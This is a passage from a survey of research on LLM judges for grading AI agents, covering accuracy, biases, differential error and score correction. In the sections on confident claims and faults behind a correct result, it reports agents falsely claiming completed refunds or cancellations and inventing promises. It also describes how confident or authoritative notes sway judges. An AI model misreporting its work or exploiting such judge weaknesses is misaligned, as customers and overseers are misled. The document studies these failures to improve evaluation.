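Some studies report much better results. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents investigate a copy of a hacked computer's disk and write reports on what happened and how to repair the damage. Three LLM judges from different developers grade the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. They give up to 3 points for finding and explaining a problem and up to 2 for the plan to fix it, and the researchers average their scores. To test the judges, a security expert graded 10 runs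 on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's and judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.94.

The judges' job was easier here than in Im's study. Each checkpoint specified a known problem and the evidence for it, so the judge only had to look for that problem in a written report. Im's judge had to read a conversation, work out what should have happened and decide whether the whole run was correct.

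The measures in *SecRespond* are also forgiving. The weighted kappa squares the size of each error, so a one-point error counts only a ninth as much as a three-point error. *SecRespond* also reports that the judges and the expert were within one point of each other on 98% of checkpoints, but on a scale from 0 to 2, a judge that always gave 1 would always be within one point of the expert. Any two of the three judges gave exactly the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints. The agreement is still impressive, but with only one expert, we can't know how often a second would have agreed.

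Agreement figures also depend on which runs are included. For *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to learn from earlier runs, two people checked a judge's labels on 200 WebArena runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. The researchers dropped five runs on which the two people disagreed and one that was inconclusive. The judge matched the human labels on 183 of the remaining 194 (94.3%), with a kappa of 0.89. Counting the six dropped runs as errors would lower agreement to 91.5%.

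The sample contained equal numbers of runs with each of the judge's two labels. This tests both labels well, but the overall figure applies to all runs only if the judge uses the labels equally often. Accuracy also varied by website. It was 100% on the shopping site and the forum, but only 84.6% on the map site.

Researchers sometimes test a judge indirectly, by using it to select training data. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi and colleagues trained a small model on the 4,923 runs that their GPT-5.4 judge scored 0.75 or higher. The same judge model then graded the trained agent on a new set of tasks, where the average score rose from 0.189 to 0.582. On OSWorld tasks, where code does the grading, the agent's success rate rose from 24.6% to 40.2% with the same tools. The OSWorld result shows that the selected runs were useful for training, but not how many of the judge's verdicts were right, because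 training can succeed even with some bad examples.

All these researchers tested judges they had chosen or built for their own work. *SecRespond* and *Hippo* at least had people grade the runs independently. Runs that the builders never used to adjust the judge make a better test, as with the Universal Verifier.

### What makes a judge more accurate

Judges do better on simple tasks. In *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge given the accessibility tree had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, and 63.0% on WorkArena++, which combines several such tasks into one. Part of this gap may be because agents succeed more often on basic tasks, which raises precision.

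Verma and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly by making the request vaguer while keeping the correct calls the same. When QwQ-32B judged calls by Llama-3.3-70B, its closeness fell from 95.6% on easy requests to 84.4% on hard ones without a reference, and from 96.6% to 87.5% with one. Across all the judges, closeness fell about 1.5 times as fast without a reference as with one.

A reference answer doesn't help every judge, however. It lowered GPT-5.4's average closeness by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, mainly because these judges penalised calls whose order differed from the reference but would have worked just as well. When Verma and colleagues gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated task, its closeness on medium and hard requests was the same as with the correct reference. This suggests that the presence of a reference affected Gemini's judgements more than the reference's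 contents did.

More evidence can improve a judge's verdicts or make them worse. Extra screenshots improved the phone judges, but Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both. The tree did help the judge identify more of the successful runs. Designers therefore need to test which inputs show the facts that determine whether a task succeeded.

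The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. Verma and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for a score on each criterion with one that let the judge answer freely. With one pairing of judge and agent, the structured prompt raised closeness by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another, it raised closeness by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Having QwQ-32B reason before answering never changed its closeness by more than 0.3 points.

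Broad questions about rare events are especially difficult for LLM judges. The GPT-4o mini judge in *AgentRewardBench* also had to decide whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. Experts found this problem in only 6.5% to 7.2% of the runs it flagged, depending on the judge's inputs, so most of the flags were false alarms.

Splitting the grading of a long research report or coding task into separate rubric items gives the judge narrower questions, but even the most advanced models still make many mistakes on them. Grading several items in one call costs less but can reduce accuracy. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts improves accuracy, although each additional vote helps less than the one before.

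### The limits of human labels

If the labels contain errors, even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of runs, the labels are right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. People and judges can also make the same mistakes, for instance because an agent's confident final message misleads both, and their agreement then makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

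Careful labelling is slow. Labelling the runs in *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, took roughly 800 hours of human work across three-way annotation, review and a second check of the hardest cases. The researchers also discarded runs that still had quality problems. This makes the labels more reliable, but it can also make the test easier than judging in practice, where unclear runs still have to be graded.

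Labels are least reliable when the criterion is open to interpretation. Im's two annotators worked for the same company but still disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 runs, and settled these cases in a meeting. They found policy compliance the hardest to agree on. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched their final labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the graders did better. Im therefore doesn't rank the graders on this question.

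Using code instead of people makes the labels consistent, but they still depend on choices made by whoever wrote the code. Verma and colleagues had a person check the code's reference scores for 120 hard requests. The person agreed with 92.7% of the individual scores, but with only 82.5% of those for parameters, because the code penalised extra parameters that the person considered valid. The best judge also depended on which standard was used, since among judges given a reference answer, QwQ-32B was closest to the code and GPT-OSS-120B was closest to the person.

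## Biases of LLM judges

A bias pushes an LLM judge's verdicts in one direction, so averaging over more runs doesn't correct it. Biases can also favour particular agents. For example, a judge that accepts confident claims gives higher scores to agents that make them, whether or not they did the work.

### How to isolate a bias

Disagreement with human labels shows that a judge makes mistakes, but not why. To find the cause, researchers change only one feature of a trajectory or of the judge's input. The verdict should stay the same after a change that doesn't affect whether the agent succeeded, such as a more confident closing message, but should go from pass to fail if the change introduces a fault.

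The original run is an essential part of the comparison, as Mohammadi's support-desk experiment shows. In 175 of its 300 runs with an inserted fault, the customer still received the right refund or escalation. A judge based on a small Qwen2.5 model, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged 45% of the 175. It seems to have detected almost half of the faults, but it also flagged many of the correct originals. Mohammadi therefore calculates

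paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

Faults that left the outcome intact raised the chance of a flag by only about five percentage points (0.048). An even smaller judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the test.

### Faults behind a correct result

In 125 of those 175 runs, including some refunds issued without an eligibility check, the agent's reply was identical to the reply in the correct original. The judge received the same input for both runs, so it could not tell them apart. It still flagged 43% of the faulty runs, because it tended to reject certain kinds of request. It rejected 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

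When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trajectory and told it to check each step, the model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 correct runs. Both changes mattered. Telling the judge to check each step did not help when it could see only the reply. When it could see every step but had to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults was 0.69. In that setup, it caught every refund that the agent issued without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 lookups of a product code that didn't exist.

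Having the judge check each step of the procedure did little to help it catch invented claims in the agent's reply. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise. Paired discrimination was 0.18 for the judge that checked each step and 0.16 for the one that saw only the reply. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trajectory, and the step-checking judge went through all six steps and passed the run. Mohammadi used only four invented sentences. The step-checking judge flagged an apology with a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs.

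Inserted faults may also differ from the mistakes that agents make on their own. Mohammadi ran the Qwen model as the agent 60 times, and a code check found that it stopped too early in 13 runs and found no other faults. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13 early stops, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted ones. The reply-only judge caught 11, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the code check.

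### Confident claims of success

An agent may tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success". Advani examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs by agents from eight model families and classified 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%) as false successes, based on phrases in the agent's final message. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a judge that accepts such claims would raise some agents' scores much more than others'.

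Advani tested five judge models on 295 of the runs. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. Advani converted the verdict and confidence into a failure score, which is the confidence if the judge answered "not completed" and 1 minus the confidence if "completed".

The study measures the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.2, and two true successes score 0.3 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

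No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt. With a plain prompt, the five judges scored between 0.48 and 0.58. Adding the task's official specification, including the expected actions, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o from 0.49 to 0.53, but didn't change Llama 3.3's score. These are older models, and the test is deliberately hard because every false success contains a confident claim, so the scores don't measure how well current judges do on an ordinary mix of runs.

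To test whether the claims caused the errors, Advani also compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish. Both kinds of run failed, so an accurate judge should give them similar scores, but the honest failure got the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt. This isn't conclusive, because agents that admit failure may also have acted differently. In a cleaner test, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of honest failures, turning them into confident reports of success. Judges based on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%).

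Hiding the agent's narration helped only slightly. Removing the final message raised the five judges' average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing all of the agent's prose raised it to 0.54. Each judge's figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so these gains could be due to chance. A benchmark also can't hide the final message when it contains the work being judged, as in a research task that asks for an answer.

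Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. The judges saw only lists of API calls, and the best AUROC was 0.54. But the test compared false successes with honest failures, and both are failed runs. A judge that correctly rejected every run would also score about 0.5, so the result doesn't show that the judges were wrong.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is asked to assess. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared two kinds of LLM judge on about 3,700 τ²-bench conversations. One saw only the conversation and rated how satisfied the customer would feel. Its ratings predicted success with an AUROC of 0.49. The other also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and assessed whether the agent had followed the policy and resolved the task. Its AUROC was 0.73. Human satisfaction ratings did not predict success either. Three annotators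 rated 150 conversations, and 57.5% of those they found satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

### Suggested conclusions

An agentic judge gathers its own evidence, so it should depend less on anyone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judge models and runs from five datasets, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each judge graded each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a one-sentence note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge grade the run three more times.

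The "harmful flip rate" is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. It reached 40% for some combinations of judge and dataset, and was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 across all five datasets. Some of these verdicts might have changed anyway, because judges aren't perfectly consistent. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge found all 200 and passed the run, but with the note, it found the same rows and failed the run.

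Brown and colleagues varied the note to find out which features mattered, using a more sensitive task in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the types of error in a failed run. A claim that an error was present had much more effect than a request to check for it. Notes also had more effect when they were worded confidently or came from a more authoritative source. A domain expert had the most influence and an earlier LLM judge the least. Naming a reviewer without giving an opinion had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. In pass-or-fail judging, even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

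On four of the five datasets, notes with false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes with false claims of success. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, perhaps because its runs often include passing tests.

Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the judges under test, compared the judges' work with and without the note. They classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful flips as "over-trust", meaning that the judge investigated and reached the correct conclusion but then adopted the note's verdict. The open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon. The Claude judges were also more likely to make a harmful flip when they took more turns. This could be because difficult runs take longer to check and leave more room for doubt, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that more investigation would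 solve the problem.

The best of four remedies was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, which cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips from 18% to 5%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion only cut them to 16%. The warning also prevented some useful corrections. The note was correct whenever the judge's initial verdict was wrong, and it corrected 30% of those verdicts without the warning and 12% with it. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, though. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter. When scoring a benchmark, it is simpler to leave earlier verdicts out of the judge's input.

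### Extra steps, invented tools and wrong arguments

*BabelJudge* includes a test for length bias that pads a correct trajectory with repeated steps and checks whether the judge prefers the padded version. It reports no results for this test, or for its tests with invented tools and wrong arguments. Its published figures are for ordinary text answers graded by one small Qwen model, which preferred a padded answer to the original in 7.5% of 40 English comparisons and 25% of 40 Hindi comparisons.

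*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on real trajectories with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents. The judge has to choose the better run in each pair. Most of the runs are natural attempts, and others contain deliberate faults. The two runs in a pair are usually of similar length, so a judge can't do well just by choosing the longer or shorter one. The labels come from other LLM judges, but two people checked 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other (kappas of 0.71 to 0.86).

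The most accurate judge, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In tasks where no tool was useful, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias". Judges also gave credit for repeating a failed call without changing it, and for completing a plan after the user had changed the request. The researchers identified these patterns by examining the judges' mistakes and don't report how common each one was.

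Pairwise judges were much less accurate on long inputs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but several did worse than chance above 32,000. Comparing two runs roughly doubles the text a judge has to read, and accuracy declined more gradually for models that scored each run separately. Longer runs may also involve harder decisions, so length is probably not the only cause.

A judge with these weaknesses can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a separate tool-use benchmark. Choosing an attempt at random gave a score of 49.3%, having Qwen-Plus as the judge choose one gave 55.1%, and always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5%. The judge achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

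### Order, length and model family

Researchers first documented several judge biases in chat evaluation, where a judge compares two answers to the same message. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that the order of the answers affected verdicts (position bias), and that judges preferred longer answers (verbosity bias) and answers similar to their own (self-preference). Panickssery and colleagues (2024) then found that models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly.

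Position bias matters only when a judge compares two runs. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as Wang and colleagues do for trajectories. Averaging cancels any advantage of going first, but it can hide inconsistent verdicts. In *BabelJudge*'s English text tests, the judge chose the better answer only 7 percentage points more often when that answer came first, yet gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs.

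Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own work may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference scores for the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the bias varies between models. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text, some older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

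The evidence for agents is mixed. Bodhwani and colleagues had judges based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score the same τ²-bench conversations from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 was about 0.8 points stricter overall, so they compared the gap between the judges for Claude agents with the gap for other agents:

(Opus score − GPT score for Claude agents) − (Opus score − GPT score for other agents) = 0.75

This could mean that a Claude judge overrates Claude agents or that a GPT judge underrates them. The difference could decide whether an agent reaches a fixed pass mark, although it barely affected the ranking of the 25 configurations in the study. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tests agents that handle complaints, also found that each of its four judges favoured its own model family most. This preference was weakest for GPT-5.

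*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) found no such effect. Judges based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored the same 30 runs, and they differed in how lenient they were overall, but not in how they treated their own model families. Self-preference may be stronger in conversations, where the judge reads more of the agent's prose, but three studies are too few to establish this.

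### Choosing a remedy

Giving the judge the full trajectory and telling it to check each step has the strongest direct support, although the evidence comes from one simulated support desk. Experiments on trajectories also support warning the judge about earlier verdicts, and weakly support hiding the agent's narration. Judging each pair of runs twice, with the order swapped, comes from chat evaluation. It is a sensible precaution for trajectories too, because it does nothing except balance the effect of position, but it doubles the number of judge calls.

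There is less evidence that asking a separate question for each criterion reduces bias. In the closest test, Advani gave the judges a checklist of five points to verify before giving a single verdict, which left their average AUROC at 0.53. Separate questions could work better if they made the judge examine each claim, such as whether the database shows the promised refund. They might not remove self-preference, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found same-family preference even when judges used rubrics.

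Combining judges from several model families can offset each judge's self-preference, but not the mistakes they share. Bodhwani and colleagues examined 87 pairs of agent configurations with similar success rates. The best single judge preferred the less successful configuration in 27 pairs, and so did the average of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Running the same judge several times has a similar limitation. Mohammadi's majority vote of three took three times as long with no measurable gain. All three votes were wrong on 32 of the 42 invented promises that it missed.

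Code is the best defence against judge bias for anything it can check, because an agent's confidence or writing style has no effect on a database comparison. That leaves the judge to assess what code can't, such as whether the record supports a promise in the final reply. But each check covers only what its designer specified. Bodhwani and colleagues found that a free check of whether the conversation had ended normally caught every run that was cut short, but those runs made up only 3.5% of 1,485 failures.

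Advani also trained a simple classifier to detect false successes from the words in a trajectory. On new tasks it had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. Advani reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs for review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge 13%, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. The classifier also relied on each domain's vocabulary, and its AUROC fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% rate were false alarms, so it is better suited to choosing runs for human review than to scoring agents.

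## Comparing agents with an imperfect judge

Developers often use an LLM judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. They keep the judge and its instructions the same, and assume that a higher score means a better agent. This assumption is safe only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions' runs.

### How judge error changes a score

As before, *s* is an agent's true success rate, *t* the judge's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. The share of runs that the judge accepts is then

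judged rate = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*) = *f* + *J* × *s*

where *J* is the Youden index, *t* − *f*. Take again the judge that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, with a *J* of 0.70. An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks gets a judged rate of 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 55%, and one that succeeds on 60% gets 62%. The true gap is 10 points, but the judge reports 7.

When the error rates are the same for both agents, *f* cancels out and the judged gap is *J* times the true gap. This makes the gap smaller, but the better agent still scores higher as long as *J* is above zero. The individual scores can still be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. This judge scores an agent correctly only if the agent succeeds on two-thirds of tasks.

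Solving the equation for *s* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*s* = (judged rate − *f*) / *J*

For the second agent, this is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

Evaluators have to estimate *f* and *J* from runs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If *q* is the judged rate over *n* runs, and the labelled runs include *m*₀ failures and *m*₁ successes, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

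[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *s*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Suppose evaluators label 100 successes and 100 failures to measure the error rates of the judge above, then use it to grade a very large number of runs by an agent that succeeds half the time. The standard error of the corrected success rate is 3.6 percentage points. If they had instead labelled 200 of the agent's runs at random and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, so in this case the judge doesn't reduce the amount of labelling they need.

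When the success rate is 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected score to be more precise than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

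### When the judge treats two agents differently

Differential error is grader error whose rate depends on which agent produced the run. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent both succeed on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of successes from either. But the judge accepts 20% of the old version's failures and 30% of the new one's, perhaps because the new version writes more convincing summaries. The old version's judged rate is then 55% and the new one's is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 60%, a five-point gap between versions that succeed equally often.

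Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates increases the false gain from 5 points to 7.1. The old version's corrected rate is 50%, which is right, but the new version's is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 57.1%. Correcting the new version's score with its own error rates gives the right answer, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%.

With other error rates, the judge's scores can exaggerate a real gain or show it as a loss. In each row below, the old version succeeds on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 20% of the old version's failures and 90% of each version's successes.

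| New version's success rate | New version's failures accepted | True gap | Judged gap | Gap corrected with old error rates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 20% | +10 | +7.0 | +10.0 |
| 50% | 30% | 0 | +5.0 | +7.1 |
| 60% | 30% | +10 | +11.0 | +15.7 |
| 54% | 10% | +4 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

The general formula is

judged gap = *J* × true gap + *D*

where *J* is the Youden index for the old version and *D* is the effect of differential error:

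*D* = (change in *t*) × (new success rate) + (change in *f*) × (1 − new success rate).

Correcting with the old error rates gives the true gap plus *D*/*J*. The correction undoes the shrinkage but magnifies the differential error, especially when *J* is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that the same 1/*J* problem arises whenever evaluators use one set of labelled examples to correct the scores of several models.

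*D* matters most when two versions are close. A *D* of 5 points can change which version scores higher if they differ by 2 points, but if they differ by 20, it changes only the size of the gap.

### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured differential error on 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all using mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold in which the model types commands. Li drew 250 issues at random and chose 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting any verdicts. Twelve pairs were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight changed the scaffold, the amount of reasoning or the model variant.

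Three judges received the project's name, the issue and the agent's patch, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared their verdicts with the benchmark's hidden tests on 8,743 patches. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through because of an outage, so Li reports its results separately.

| Judge | Median false positive rate (range across agents) | Median false negative rate |
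|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% |

The judges accepted most correct patches but also many wrong ones, and the false positive rate varied enormously between agents. Part of this variation could come from the issues, because a strong agent fails mainly on hard ones, where a wrong patch may be difficult to spot whoever wrote it. Li therefore compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issues.

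The judges still accepted a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its relative false positive rate averaged 0.82 across the judges. This adjusted rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this difference was smaller, so they were worse at telling correct patches from failed ones when the agent was stronger.

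Li repeated the test with eight agents that use a different scaffold, OpenHands, and found an average correlation of 0.94, so the pattern isn't specific to mini-SWE-agent. However, the issues and judges were the same as in the first test. Neither result shows why the judges do this. Stronger agents may write wrong patches that look more convincing, but Li did not test that explanation.

The tests could also be at fault. If faulty tests reject many correct patches by strong agents, a judge that accepts those patches will appear to make mistakes. Li asked GPT-5.5 to review 489 patches with access to the maintainers' fix and tests, but not to the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. However, it disagreed about as often for weak agents as for strong ones, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.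 GPT-5.5 could make the same mistakes as the judges, and the two human reviewers Li planned to use had not yet supplied any labels.

### What a developer would have concluded

Twenty pairs and three judges make 60 comparisons. For each one, Li calculated two 95% intervals for the gap, one from the judge's verdicts and one from the test results.

In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. These improvements may still be real, since the new version had the higher test score in six of the eight. In three other comparisons, the judge's verdicts did not show an improvement that the tests did establish. None of the 20 new versions was significantly worse by the tests, so no judge could have confidently preferred a significantly worse version.

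One pair consisted of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later version with a newer scaffold and more reasoning. The test score changed by −0.4 points from the first to the second, with an interval from −5.2 to 4.4. The score rose by 8.0 points when GPT-5 mini was the judge and by 9.6 points when GPT-6 Sol was, and both intervals excluded zero. For the upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the test score rose by 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 8.9, while the gains measured with the three judges ranged from 10 to 16 points.

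On average, the new versions solved about 6 percentage points more issues than the old ones, and the judges overstated this gain by 2.8 points. Without differential error, the judges would have understated the gain. Li found a statistically detectable differential error in 32 of the 60 comparisons, while a simulated judge that treated all agents alike produced one in about 1% of comparisons.

The judges and the tests led to different conclusions in 18% of comparisons. That is less than the 33% in the simulation without differential error, probably because the judges favoured stronger agents, which partly offset the usual shrinkage of the gap. Using a judge without differential error mostly leads to missing real improvements, whereas using these judges more often led to overconfident claims of improvement. Such overconfidence is usually the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether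 to release a new version.

The judges did much better at ranking all 35 agents, where their rank correlations with the tests were 0.71 to 0.79. A judge that ranks agents well overall may therefore still be unreliable on a single upgrade.

### Reusing old error rates

A developer who has already labelled the old version's runs might want to use them to correct the new version's score. Li tried this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, and it made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The average error in the gap rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points:

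| Judge | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected with old rates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The judges' median Youden indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38. With an index of 0.25, the correction multiplies every error by four, so a differential error of 5 points becomes one of 20 points. It also magnifies the sampling noise. In 35% of comparisons, the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to 0% or 100%.

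Noise explains only part of the failure. The correction made the average error 1.7 times as large in simulations without differential error, but 5.2 times as large in the real data. It did much less harm with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, raising the error from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches that model graded. In AgentRewardBench's web-agent runs, correcting one agent's score with the judge's error rates on another agent raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

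*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) seems to report the opposite from the same web-agent runs. Huang trained a model to convert a judge's verdict into a probability of success, and tested it on an agent whose runs were not in its training data. The converted verdicts had a lower average squared error than the raw ones for both graders and all four agents.

The two results are compatible. A raw verdict is either 0 or 1, so replacing a 1 with 0.7 reduces the penalty when the verdict is wrong. That can improve predictions for individual runs without improving the estimated gap between two agents. Huang's method also doesn't divide by *J*. A developer who wants to know which agent is better should give more weight to Li's result, because it measures the error in the gap.

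### When the judge and the benchmark use different standards

The most serious failure in Li's study involved customer-service agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 τ-bench tasks four times. On the retail tasks, τ-bench's database check gave Claude a success rate of 71.1% and GPT-4o 62.0%. Three of the four judges also scored Claude higher but overestimated the nine-point gap at 11 to 21 points. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1, so a developer who relied on it would have confidently chosen the agent with the lower benchmark score.

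Li traced much of this to one rule. Under the policy, an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, with an average of 7.4 violations in each successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, with an average of 0.5 violations. The database check does not test for this rule, but the judge's instructions required the agent to follow the policy.

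Across the retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations (about 90%) and cited this rule in 32% of those rejections. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successes (about 68%) and never cited the rule. If it had accepted the conversations in which it cited the rule, it would have rejected only about 61% of Claude's successes, and most of its preference for GPT-4o would probably have disappeared. This estimate is rough because the judge might have rejected some of those conversations for other reasons.

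The judge may have been right, since it applied a policy rule that the benchmark did not. If a company needs agents to follow that rule, for instance because its software can't handle a message and a tool call together, GPT-6 Sol's verdicts are more relevant than the database check. The database check is the better measure if the company cares only whether customers get the correct refund or exchange, because it then makes little sense to reject a correct exchange over the format of a turn.

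A single verdict that combines both standards helps neither company. It is better to decide in advance which rules make a run a failure and to report the others separately. Code can count turns that contain both a message and a tool call, so this rule didn't need a judge.

Combining the judges helped on τ-bench because they erred in opposite directions. When Li counted a conversation as successful only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the error in the gap fell to 0.5 points on retail tasks and 2.7 on airline tasks. On SWE-bench, where the judges were all biased toward stronger agents, a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for single judges.

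### Do the agents' own reports cause the bias?

One possible cause of differential error is that some agents describe their work more persuasively than others. Li tested this in a randomised experiment with 21 coding agents and 100 issues. Each judge graded each patch three times: on its own, with the agent's final message about it, and with the same agent's message about another issue. The unrelated message was included to test whether adding any text at all affects the verdict.

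Showing the judges the agent's own message along with the patch had no measurable effect on the share of failed patches they accepted. Compared with grading the patch alone, that share changed by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three intervals included zero, and the largest increase within any of them was 3.5 points. The unrelated message had no measurable effect either.

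The final messages also can't have caused the bias in the main experiment, because the judges there never received them. The bias must have come from something in the patches or from a fault in the tests that GPT-5.5 did not detect.

This result differs from Advani's finding that confident closing messages can change verdicts. Advani rewrote messages to make false claims, whereas Li used the messages the agents had written. Li's judges could also inspect the whole patch, while customer-service judges have to work out from a conversation whether the agent did what it claimed. Li's result is no reason to trust agents' claims when the judge has less direct evidence.

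### How far the results apply

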